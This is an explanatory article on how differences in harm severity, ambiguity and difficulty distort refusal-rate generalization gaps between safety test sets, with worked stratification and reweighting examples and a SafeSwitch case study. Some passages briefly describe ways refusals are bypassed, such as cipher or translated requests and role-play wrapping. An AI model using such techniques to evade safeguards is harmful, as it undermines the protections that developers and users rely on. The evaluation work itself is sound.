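# Matching difficulty and harm severity between in-distribution and held-out safety test sets

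## How the make-up of a test set distorts the generalization gap

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. No training set can cover every such request, so researchers want to know whether a model that learned to refuse one collection of them will also refuse others. The usual test compares how often the model refuses requests like those in its training data with how often it refuses requests from another source. A drop in refusals can indicate a failure to generalize, but part of it may come from the choice of test requests. The second set may contain more requests that models in general refuse less often, because the requests are milder or their wording is more innocent.

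### Refusal, compliance and the judge

A base model has been pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus but has had no instruction or safety tuning. Developers usually add this tuning in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, and in reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards the better of its own answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional safety training as sorting requests into safe ones, which the model should answer in full, and unsafe ones, which it should refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that refusals tend to be formulaic, with an apology followed by a statement of inability. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also trained models to give partial answers that leave out the dangerous detail, and these fit the two-way scheme less well.

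Counting refusals requires a rule for responses that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 topics, counts a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. It counts everything else, including gibberish, as refusal. When Xie, Qi and colleagues put the requests into Morse code or a cipher, most models produced nonsense and their compliance rates fell, in some cases by more than 60 percentage points, with no gain in safety.

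A judge, now usually another language model, applies the rule to each response. Its verdicts give the refusal rate and the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that the model complied. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. In one experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a judge labelled refusal and harm separately, and marked as harmful only 62 percent of a base model's non-refusing responses to unsafe prompts.

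Some judges make many more mistakes than others. Xie and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their small fine-tuned model scored 0.81, while a search for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37. Mistakes that are equally common on both test sets distort a comparison only to a limited extent. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that three alternative judges agreed with the main one on only 85 to 91 percent of individual compliance labels, yet swapping judges changed the compliance rate on held-out requests by at most 0.65 points. Mistakes that depend on the kind of request are a bigger problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six model judges were fairly reliable on overt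 harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A test set with more advice requests therefore has noisier scores as well as milder content.

### How a held-out test works

The in-distribution set contains requests that the model did not see in training but that come from the same source as its safety training data. The held-out set comes from a source, topic or style that the safety training did not cover. The generalization gap is the refusal rate on the in-distribution set minus the refusal rate on the held-out set. A model that refuses 95 percent of the in-distribution requests and 80 percent of the held-out requests has a gap of 15 percentage points.

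Not all papers use these terms this way. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, for example, uses "held-out" for unseen prompts from the same collection as the training data, which are in-distribution by the definition above.

This definition requires only that the requests in a held-out set come from a source not used in training. A new source can have a different mix of content, so the held-out requests may differ from the in-distribution ones in how severe the harm is and how obvious it is.

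### Severity, ambiguity, clarity of malice and difficulty

Severity is how bad the consequences would be if a model fully answered a request and someone acted on the answer. (Some rating scales, including one that Yuan and colleagues use for responses, also include the likelihood of harm.) A request for a plan to poison a city's reservoir is about as severe as requests get, but it is also easy to refuse because its purpose is obvious and no developer's policy allows it. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, which overall complied with requests about child-related crimes and sexual crimes only about 9 to 11 percent of the time.

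Ambiguity is how far reasonable people or policies disagree on whether the model should refuse. For example, a tenant might ask whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. An answer can do little harm, but it is legal advice, which is one of SORRY-Bench's categories. Most models in the 2024 tests answered such requests, while Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all of them. On a test set that scores any answer as a failure, the tenant's question is therefore a hard item despite its low harm. Policies also change over time. Earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on adult topics, but GPT-4o mostly answered them, in line with a policy document OpenAI published in May 2024.

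Clarity of malice is how openly the wording states a harmful purpose. "How do I open this kind of lock without a key?" and "How do I open my neighbour's lock while she is at work?" require the same instructions and could lead to the same damage. Yuan and colleagues show how much wording can matter with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the neutral version in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one. Yuan and colleagues sort requests into benign, dual-use (the intent is unclear) and malicious, but concede that these judgments are partly subjective.

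Difficulty is how often models of a stated kind fail to refuse a request that they should refuse. The kind of model matters because the same request can be hard for one model and easy for another. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Tamil, the severity of the requests stayed the same, but the compliance rate of Llama-3-8B rose by 33 points and that of Vicuna-7B, an older model that is weak in Tamil, fell by 22.

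### The confound in numbers

Refusal rates depend heavily on the subject of the request. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open-weight models on harmful requests in seven areas. Average compliance ranged from 14.7 percent for human trafficking to 85.7 percent for the design of surveillance systems, so the same five models would score 71 points apart on a test set about trafficking and one about surveillance. The area of the request accounted for 36 percent of the variation in scores, and the model for 15 percent. Bugaud chose areas that differ in how heavily the law regulates them, so the gap between two ordinary benchmarks is probably smaller. But ordinary benchmarks also differ. For *HELM Safety*, a public suite that runs many models through several safety benchmarks, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports pass rates of 92 to 94 percent on the easier refusal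 sets and 67 percent on HarmBench, where about a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text.

An invented example shows how such differences affect a generalization gap. Suppose raters sort the requests in both test sets into three strata (groups of requests that share a value of some measured trait): severe, moderate, and mild or ambiguous.

| Stratum | Share of in-distribution set | Refusal rate, in-distribution | Share of held-out set | Refusal rate, held-out | Difference in refusal rate |
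|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 98% | 20% | 96% | 2 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 90% | 30% | 85% | 5 points |
| Mild or ambiguous | 10% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Whole set | 100% | 91.8% | 100% | 72.2% | 19.6 points |

Each total is the average of the three refusal rates, weighted by the shares. For the in-distribution set that is 0.6 × 98 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.8, and for the held-out set 0.2 × 96 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.5 × 55 = 72.2. The generalization gap is 19.6 points, although the model does at most 5 points worse on the held-out requests in any stratum. Most of the gap arises because mild or ambiguous requests, which this model often answers in either set, make up half of the held-out set but only a tenth of the in-distribution set. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the safety training had transferred badly. If both sets had the same mix, the gap would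 be between 2 and 5 points. Its exact value depends on the mix chosen, and statistical decomposition makes that choice explicit.

The bias can also make the gap look too small. If the in-distribution set has the milder mix (20, 30 and 50 percent) and keeps its refusal rates of 98, 90 and 60 percent, its overall refusal rate falls to 76.6 percent. Suppose the held-out set has the more blatant mix (60, 30 and 10 percent) and the model generalizes badly, refusing only 88, 78 and 45 percent of requests in the three strata. The overall held-out rate is then 80.7 percent. The model refuses 10 to 15 points less often in every stratum, yet the measured gap is *minus* 4.1 points, as if the model were safer on unfamiliar requests. This is arguably the worse error, because a developer who sees a negative gap has no reason to look further.

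The sets can differ in traits other than severity. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, warn that when a benchmark draws its benign, dual-use and malicious prompts independently, the malicious ones may also be more technical and the benign ones easier, so any change in behaviour could have several causes. The size of the distortion depends on how much the mixes of prompts differ. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared refusal rates across demographic groups and adjusted for the fact that some groups appear in toxic prompts more often than others. The adjustment was at most 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken. Two benchmarks by different makers can easily differ more in their mix of prompts than these groups did.

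### A real case: SafeSwitch

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an ordinary cross-benchmark test of a method called SafeSwitch. In SafeSwitch, small classifiers called probers use the model's internal activations to estimate whether it is about to comply with a harmful request. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, a modified output layer called the refusal head steers the response towards a refusal with an explanation. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from SORRY-Bench, from TrustLLM or from both, and tested each version on both benchmarks. TrustLLM is a broader benchmark whose safety part covers jailbreaks (rewordings meant to get around a refusal), toxic content and misuse, according to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025). The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B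 complied with.

| Training data of the refusal head | Compliance on SORRY-Bench | Compliance on TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 58.11 | 19.19 |
| SORRY-Bench | 13.33 | 8.93 |
| TrustLLM | 29.56 | 9.88 |
| Both | 6.56 | 7.57 |

Han and colleagues score every response as either compliance or refusal, so each refusal rate here is 100 percent minus the compliance rate. With the TrustLLM head, the model refused 90.1 percent of requests on TrustLLM and 70.4 percent on SORRY-Bench, a generalization gap of 19.7 points. With the SORRY-Bench head, it refused 86.7 percent on SORRY-Bench and 91.1 percent on TrustLLM, a gap of minus 4.4 points. They conclude that the SORRY-Bench head generalizes better, likely because SORRY-Bench covers a wider variety of harmful requests.

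The two benchmarks were not matched on severity or difficulty, and the first row of the table suggests that difficulty could explain the gaps. Before a refusal head was added, the model already complied three times as often on SORRY-Bench as on TrustLLM. Because SORRY-Bench is harder for this model, a head trained on TrustLLM and tested on SORRY-Bench will tend to show a large gap, and a head trained and tested the other way round will tend to show a small or negative one, regardless of what either head has learned.

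The generalization gap looks quite different when each head is measured against the untreated model. The TrustLLM head cuts compliance by 49 percent on both its own benchmark and SORRY-Bench, so by this measure it is equally effective on the held-out set. The SORRY-Bench head cuts compliance by 77 percent on its own benchmark and 53 percent on TrustLLM. Proportional cuts also have a weakness, because some compliance may be impossible to train away. Even the head trained on both benchmarks leaves 7.57 percent compliance on TrustLLM, perhaps partly because some prompts in harmful-prompt benchmarks are not harmful.

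Part of the original conclusion still holds. On TrustLLM, the head trained on SORRY-Bench did slightly better than the head trained on TrustLLM itself, 8.93 against 9.88. Both heads were tested on the same requests, so a difference in mix can't explain the result. The margin is less than one point, but it suggests that SORRY-Bench makes good training material. Variety may not be the reason, because SORRY-Bench also has more requests that the untreated model answered, and practice on hard cases may carry over to easy ones.

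Two details of the set-up make the comparison even less reliable. Han and colleagues trained the probers on SORRY-Bench requests in every version of the system, so SORRY-Bench was not fully held out for the version with the TrustLLM head. They also describe an 80/20 split between training and evaluation data for the probers but none for the refusal head. If the in-distribution scores include requests that the head saw in training, those scores are too high and both gaps are too large.

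## The statistics of separating prompt mix from failure to generalize

Correcting a comparison like the one between SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM requires each stratum's share of each test set and the model's refusal rate within it, not just total refusal rates. The invented three-stratum example includes these shares and rates, and its generalization gap is 91.8 − 72.2 = 19.6 points.

### Giving both sets the same mix

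The simplest correction is to recompute the in-distribution refusal rate with the held-out set's shares, which gives 0.2 × 98 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 76.6. The mix of requests accounts for 15.2 points of the drop (91.8 to 76.6), and the other 4.4 points (76.6 to 72.2) are the like-for-like gap. Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with different age profiles.

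In symbols, let *p* and *q* be a stratum's shares of the in-distribution and held-out sets, and let *a* and *b* be the model's refusal rates there. Summing over strata,

gap = Σ *pa* − Σ *qb* = Σ (*p* − *q*)*a* + Σ *q*(*a* − *b*).

On the right-hand side, Σ (*p* − *q*)*a* is the part due to mix and Σ *q*(*a* − *b*) is the like-for-like gap.

The calculation can also use the in-distribution shares, which raises the held-out refusal rate to 0.6 × 96 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 55 = 88.6. The like-for-like gap is then 91.8 − 88.6 = 3.2 points, and the mix accounts for 16.4 points.

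The two answers differ because the model's shortfall is 2 points on severe requests and 5 points on the rest, and the in-distribution mix has three times as many severe requests. If the shortfall were the same in every stratum, every mix would give the same like-for-like gap.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 4.4 is how much less often the model refuses the held-out requests than in-distribution requests of the same severity. A developer who expects users to send requests like the held-out ones needs this number. The 3.2 is how much refusals would fall if requests came from the new source but were as severe as the in-distribution ones. This number is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether the model still refuses blatant requests on new topics.

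Other reference mixes are possible too. Al Hasan and Biswas used a pooled one for their comparison of demographic groups. They split the prompts into benign and toxic, computed each group's refusal rate in both strata, and averaged the two with the shares that benign and toxic prompts have in the benchmark as a whole. Two strata are few, and differences in severity among the toxic prompts stay in the adjusted figures. Applied to the invented example, five reference mixes give these results:

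| Reference mix | Severe / moderate / mild | In-distribution refusal rate | Held-out refusal rate | Like-for-like gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 20 / 30 / 50 | 76.6% | 72.2% | 4.4 points |
| In-distribution set | 60 / 30 / 10 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 3.2 points |
| Both sets pooled equally | 40 / 30 / 30 | 84.2% | 80.4% | 3.8 points |
| Proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*) | 39 / 39 / 22 | 86.6% | 82.8% | 3.8 points |
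| Proportional to the smaller share | 33 / 50 / 17 | 87.7% | 83.7% | 4.0 points |

Here the choice of mix hardly matters, because the model does worse on held-out requests in every stratum. It can matter a lot when the strata disagree. Suppose the model refused 90, 90 and 68 percent of the held-out requests, making it 8 points worse on severe ones and 8 points better on mild ones. The like-for-like gap would then be plus 4.0 points with the in-distribution mix and minus 2.4 with the held-out mix. An analyst using the first mix would report that safety training transferred imperfectly, while one using the second would report that the model was more careful on new requests. The refusal rates by stratum would show that the model refused fewer of the severe requests and more of the mild ones.

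Reversals like this also occur in real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to split the difference between two groups' averages in the same way, usually with a regression instead of strata. They compared the hospital mortality of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so many may be noise. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions and advise against averaging them, since averaging a positive and a negative answer hides the disagreement.

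### The three-term decomposition

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two sets on a third mix, the "shared distribution", which gives most weight to the kinds of request that are common in both sets. In their preferred version, a stratum's weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). For the invented example, this gives 0.15 for severe requests, 0.15 for moderate ones and 0.083 for mild ones, or about 39, 39 and 22 percent of the total.

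The drop in refusals then splits into three steps:

| Step | Refusal rate before and after | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution requests, from their own mix to the shared mix | 91.8% to 86.6% | 5.2 points |
| Shared mix, from in-distribution to held-out requests | 86.6% to 82.8% | 3.8 points |
| Held-out requests, from the shared mix to their own mix | 82.8% to 72.2% | 10.6 points |

The 5.2 points measure a weakness the model already has on familiar material. The in-distribution set contains many severe requests, which the model almost always refuses, and these hide its worse record on the kinds of request found in both sets. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the training data to address this kind of drop. In safety training, that could mean giving more weight to existing moderate and mild examples.

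The 3.8-point gap is between requests that have the same mix of severity and differ only in source, so it is the best candidate for a failure to generalize.

The 10.6 points come from requests that are common in the held-out set and rare in the in-distribution set, which here are the mild ones. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting more examples of that kind. The figure also includes some failure to generalize, because the calculation uses the model's refusal rates on held-out requests. With the in-distribution rates, the same step would account for 10.0 points. The other 0.6 is failure on unfamiliar requests, and adding it to the 3.8 gives the 4.4 that came from reweighting to the held-out mix. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two mix terms is somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

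Their experiments on census data show how the terms behave when the cause of a drop is known. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under to predict whether someone had a job lost about 17.4 points of accuracy on the general population. The decomposition attributed 17.2 of those points to the step from the shared mix to the target's own mix, where people over 25 enter. When the training data included some older people but too few, that step accounted for 5.2 points, and the loss from the training mix to the shared mix rose from 0.2 to 2.0 points.

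In a third census experiment, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the data, then trained a model on residents of West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Its accuracy in Maryland was 61 percent instead of 70. The like-for-like term was the largest, at 6.3 points, and without education in the data it looked like a real difference between the states in who has a job. After they added education, a model trained on West Virginia reached 70 percent in Maryland. Part of a like-for-like gap can therefore be a difference in mix on a trait that nobody measured. In a safety test, a 3.8-point gap after matching on severity could still arise because the held-out requests are less openly malicious.

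### Estimating the weights with a classifier

With three strata, an analyst can read the shares off a table. For many traits or continuous traits, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict from a request's traits which set it came from. If the two sets are the same size, each request's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the other set. This weighting gives the most influence to kinds of request that are about equally likely to come from either set, and little to kinds that clearly belong to one.

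Suppose both sets contain 300 requests. There are 180 severe requests in the in-distribution set and 60 in the held-out set, so a severe request has a 25 percent chance of being a held-out one. For moderate requests the chance is 50 percent and for mild ones 83 percent. In-distribution requests therefore get weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.83, and held-out requests get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.17. Averaging the refusals with these weights gives 86.6 and 82.8 percent, the same as before. (If the sets differ in size, a further formula corrects the probabilities for the base rate.)

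Cai and colleagues allow the classifier to use any set of features, including metadata such as ratings, instead of the full text, but the choice of features can decide the result. In a satellite-image experiment, they compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to make its internal features look alike across old and new images, and used each model's own features for the decomposition. For the ordinary model, the two mix terms accounted for nearly all of the lost accuracy (2.8 and 4.6 points), and the like-for-like term accounted for none. For the other model, the like-for-like term accounted for 5.3 of about 7 points. Safety evaluators should therefore state which traits they matched on before calling the remaining drop a failure to generalize.

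### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes some answers count much more than others, so the result depends on fewer requests. To match the held-out mix, the 180 severe, 90 moderate and 30 mild in-distribution requests need weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 (each stratum's held-out share divided by its in-distribution share). Survey statisticians summarize the loss of precision with Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the weights sum to 60 + 90 + 150 = 300 and their squares to 20 + 90 + 750 = 860, so the effective sample size is 90,000 / 860, or about 105, meaning the 300 requests give roughly as precise an estimate as 105 equally weighted ones.

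Almost all of the loss comes from the 30 mild requests, which now carry half the total weight. Changing the answer to one mild request moves the reweighted refusal rate by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for a severe request.

With 300 requests in each set, the raw gap of 19.6 points has a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points, so it is clearly real. The like-for-like gap of 4.4 points has a margin of about 10, so it is compatible with no failure to generalize and also with a drop of 14 points. Using the in-distribution mix gives more precision here, because the model answers severe requests so consistently, but it still leaves a gap of 3.2 plus or minus 4.7 points. The test is too small to show that matching "explained away" the gap.

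Adding requests to the sparse stratum helps more than any refinement of the weights. With 120 more mild requests in the in-distribution set, the margin of error on the 4.4-point estimate would fall from about 10 points to 6.4.

The shared distribution also reduces the problem, since no request can receive a weight above 1. The effective sample sizes are about 242 for the in-distribution set and 219 for the held-out set. However, the answer applies to a mix that neither set has. The classifier is also an estimate, so the margin of error should include its uncertainty. Cai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the data, redoes the whole calculation on each and looks at how much the results vary.

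### When the sets barely overlap

Reweighting can't create requests that a set does not contain. Suppose the in-distribution set had no mild requests, only severe and moderate ones in a ratio of two to one. Matching the held-out mix would then require dividing by zero. The raw gap would be 23.1 points, which would split into 1.4 for the step to the shared mix, 3.5 for the like-for-like gap and 18.2 for the step to the held-out mix. The 18.2 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the model would refuse mild in-distribution requests. It refuses 55 percent of mild held-out requests, so an in-distribution rate of 60 percent would mean little failure to generalize, while 95 percent would mean a great deal.

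An analyst could estimate the missing results for mild requests with a regression that extends the trend from severe and moderate ones, but the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the trend rather than on observed refusals. It is safer to report the like-for-like gap for severe and moderate requests and state that it covers only half of the held-out set.

Overlap can also exist but be too thin. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study strict overlap, which for test sets means that the probability that a request comes from the held-out set lies between some small number η and 1 − η for every combination of traits. They prove that under this condition no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. In the invented example, η is 1/6, which caps accuracy at 83 percent, and the best possible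 guess based on severity is right 70 percent of the time.

The proof implies a quick check for poor overlap, which is whether a classifier can almost always tell which set a request came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compiled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from a language model's internal activations, split into simpler features. The classifier was right 96.6 percent of the time. The bound does not apply directly to a choice among 18 datasets, but if a two-way classifier did as well on two test sets of equal size, some requests would have to be at least 28 times as common in one set as in the other. Weights based on such features would depend on a handful of unusual prompts.

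Many of the features that identify a dataset, such as the email formatting and code patterns Fomin mentions, have nothing to do with harm. Matching on everything a classifier can detect is therefore a bad idea, and matching on a few rated traits is more workable. D'Amour and colleagues point out that each additional trait makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair, but also makes the two groups easier to tell apart, which reduces the overlap. No statistical test can determine how many traits to use.

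Sometimes an analysis should report no corrected number. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to surveys in which language models stand in for human consumers. Its procedure marks a correction as unavailable when overlap is too poor, and in one set of experiments it withheld 99 of 12,000 attempted estimates.

They also simulated data missing for a reason that no measured trait captures. When people's chance of responding depended on the answer they would have given, intervals designed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so at most 0.2 percent of the time. Safety benchmarks can have a similar flaw if the makers of a held-out set kept only requests that earlier models had answered. They would then have selected on something close to the outcome itself, and matching on severity won't correct for that.

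### Matching, stratifying or weighting

One-to-one matching within strata is the easiest method to explain. In the invented example, it pairs 60 severe, 90 moderate and 30 mild requests from each set and discards the other 120 in each. The 180 pairs have the mix in the last row of the first table, and the like-for-like gap is 4.0 points. Readers can inspect the pairs to judge whether they are comparable. The drawbacks are that matching discards data and that the result applies only to the kinds of request that were matched.

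Matching on the text itself is much harder. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) note that exact matching is infeasible because documents differ in too many ways. They also note that matching on an estimated probability of group membership can pair texts that have little in common. For example, one request might be likely to come from the held-out set because it is about tax law, and another equally likely because it contains a typing error. Mozer and colleagues used human ratings of matched pairs to compare more than 100 text-matching methods, and found a trade-off between the number of matches and their quality. They recommend having people check the pairs, which is relatively easy with text because a reader can see at once whether two documents are alike.

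Stratification keeps every request as long as each stratum occurs in both sets. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it on a similar problem, after rewriting benchmark prompts in different styles failed more often for hard questions and left the new set too easy. To correct for this, it sorted the original prompts into ten strata by the average score of all the evaluated models, then weighted each stratum by its share of the original benchmark. But the number of strata multiplies with each variable added. Three levels of severity, three of ambiguity and ten topics make 90 strata, so 300 requests would average about three per stratum.

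Classifier-based weights can handle many traits at once because the classifier smooths over empty cells, but the analyst has to trust its probabilities. An overconfident classifier will push the weights of comparable requests towards zero, and a reader can't spot this by looking at the requests.

For a typical safety test with a few hundred requests and one or two rated traits, stratification is probably the best default, because readers can see the refusal rate in each stratum and apply whatever mix they prefer. Classifier weights make more sense with thousands of requests. None of the methods removes errors in the ratings, and these errors can leave part of the mix effect in place. Measuring refusals in log-odds instead of percentage points also changes the split between the mix effect and the like-for-like difference.

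### When matching removes the shift under study

If real users send more ambiguous requests than the safety training data contain, matching the test sets on ambiguity removes part of the shift that the model will face and that the test was designed to measure. A developer might see a like-for-like gap of 4.4 points and release a model that answers more than a quarter of the harmful requests in the held-out set.

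Epidemiologists call this problem over-adjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated study of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, educated women smoke less and smoking raises the risk of cancer, so education affects risk partly through smoking. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. After adjustment for smoking, the increase appeared to be 13 points, because the adjustment removed a protective route and left the harmful ones. Over-adjustment can therefore exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it. In refusal tests, matching lowers the gap when the held-out set is milder and raises it when the held-out set is more blatant.

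Smit and colleagues stress that whether an adjustment counts as over-adjustment depends on the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. The raw gap correctly measures how much less often the model will refuse when requests come from the new source, because ambiguity is one of the ways the source affects refusals. To find out whether the model treats equally ambiguous requests differently because they are unfamiliar, the analyst has to adjust for ambiguity.

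The objection is therefore correct about the size of the risk, but it does not show that the raw gap measures generalization. In the invented example, the model refuses only 60 percent of familiar mild requests. Of the 19.6-point gap, 15.2 points would appear even on requests from the training source if their mix changed. Training on more topics would do little to reduce those 15.2 points, but more training on mild requests might help. Reporting both the raw gap and the like-for-like gap shows a developer how large the drop is and which remedy to try.

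Leaving the trait under study out of the matching also helps. For example, suppose the held-out set consists of role-play prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a story. The story makes the malice less obvious, so raters will score these prompts lower on clarity of malice. Matching on that score would compare them with requests without role-play whose malice is equally unclear, which would remove much of the effect of the role-play. Severity is safer to match on, as long as raters judge the underlying request and ignore the story.

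Matching on the outcome is the extreme case. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of two models has confidence that better reflects its accuracy. It compares the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78 percent of the questions. This is sensible because the paper studies confidence, and accuracy is a nuisance variable. But matching two test sets on their proportion of refusals would make the generalization gap zero by construction. Matching on difficulty scores from models that had the same safety training is a milder form of the same mistake, since those scores already reflect the failure to generalize.

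If a developer knows what users send, that mix is a better reference than either test set. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing a score weighted by use in deployment alongside a benchmark's plain average. Suppose that 10 percent of the harmful requests in a product's logs are severe, 30 percent moderate and 60 percent mild. The model in the invented example would refuse 72.8 percent of them if they resembled its training source and 68.1 percent if they resembled the held-out source. The like-for-like gap is 4.7 points, but the model would answer 27 percent of the harmful requests even if all of them resembled its training source.

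## What image and arithmetic test sets taught about matching difficulty

The corrections described so far work only if someone has measured the severity or difficulty of each request accurately. Between 2018 and 2020, image recognition researchers found how much noise in that measurement can distort a comparison. They built new test sets meant to be as hard as well-known older ones, but models did worse on the new sets. Anyone who matches harmful requests on rated severity faces the same statistical problem.

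### A copy of ImageNet that was harder than the original

For years, developers tuned image classifiers against the same test images, so high scores might have resulted from that tuning. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) copied the test set of CIFAR-10, an image collection, as closely as possible and found that a broad range of deep learning models lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on the copy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". The team matched the new set, now usually called ImageNet-v2, to the original on a measure of how easily people recognize each image.

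Recht and colleagues took candidate images from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, and kept to a similar upload period. Paid annotators saw grids of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten annotators judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. A low value suggests a confusing picture or a wrong label, and a high value suggests an obvious picture. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the old set. They then drew ten candidates per class to match it. For example, if 40 percent of the old goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.

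The new images seemed to match the old ones in difficulty or be slightly easier, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 compared with 0.71. Yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent. Chance could explain only about 1 point either way in a set of this size. Overuse of the old test images was also an unlikely cause, because later models had the most opportunity to adapt to them but lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers failed to generalize to images even slightly harder than those in the original set.

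They also built two easier versions from the same candidates:

| How the new images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels and came from the same website, but accuracy on them varied by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest of the more recent neural networks in the study. Selection frequency clearly had a large effect on accuracy, which made the first row puzzling. Either the models were fragile in a way selection frequency did not capture, or the matching had failed.

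### Why matching on a noisy rating fails

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching had failed, and that it would have failed even with perfectly honest and unbiased annotators. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. To find fair coins that match the rigged ones, someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one in 1,024 will pass. The chosen coins and the rigged ones cannot be told apart by their first ten flips, but the chosen coins are still fair, and another ten flips would produce about five heads each.

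The same thing happened with the images. ImageNet had already been filtered for recognizable pictures, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would tick it. Suppose an image from each source has a measured frequency of 0.75. Among the Flickr candidates, images with a true frequency below 0.75 are more common than images above it, so the Flickr image probably scored higher than its true frequency. The ImageNet image's true frequency is more likely to be above 0.75, because it comes from a better collection. Pairing the two therefore matches an easier ImageNet image with a harder Flickr one. This effect is called regression to the mean. When items chosen for their scores are measured again, their scores tend to move back towards the average of the pool they came from.

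The direction of the error in a safety test depends on the pool from which the held-out requests are chosen. If the makers of the held-out set search a pool of mostly mild requests for ones that match a severe in-distribution set, the requests they choose will be milder than their ratings suggest. The model will refuse fewer of them, and the generalization gap will look too large. If the pool is mostly extreme requests, the chosen ones will be more severe than their ratings suggest, which can hide a real failure to generalize.

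### How many raters are enough

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a simple case exactly, and it carries over to severity ratings. Suppose each of *n* raters answers yes or no to "Would this request lead to severe harm?", and a request's true severity is the share of all possible raters who would answer yes. In the candidate pool, true severity follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape (they are unrelated to the refusal rates *a* and *b* in the earlier formula). The average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more alike the candidates are. In the in-distribution set, true severity follows a beta distribution with *a* + 1 in place of *a*, so the requests are somewhat more severe on average.

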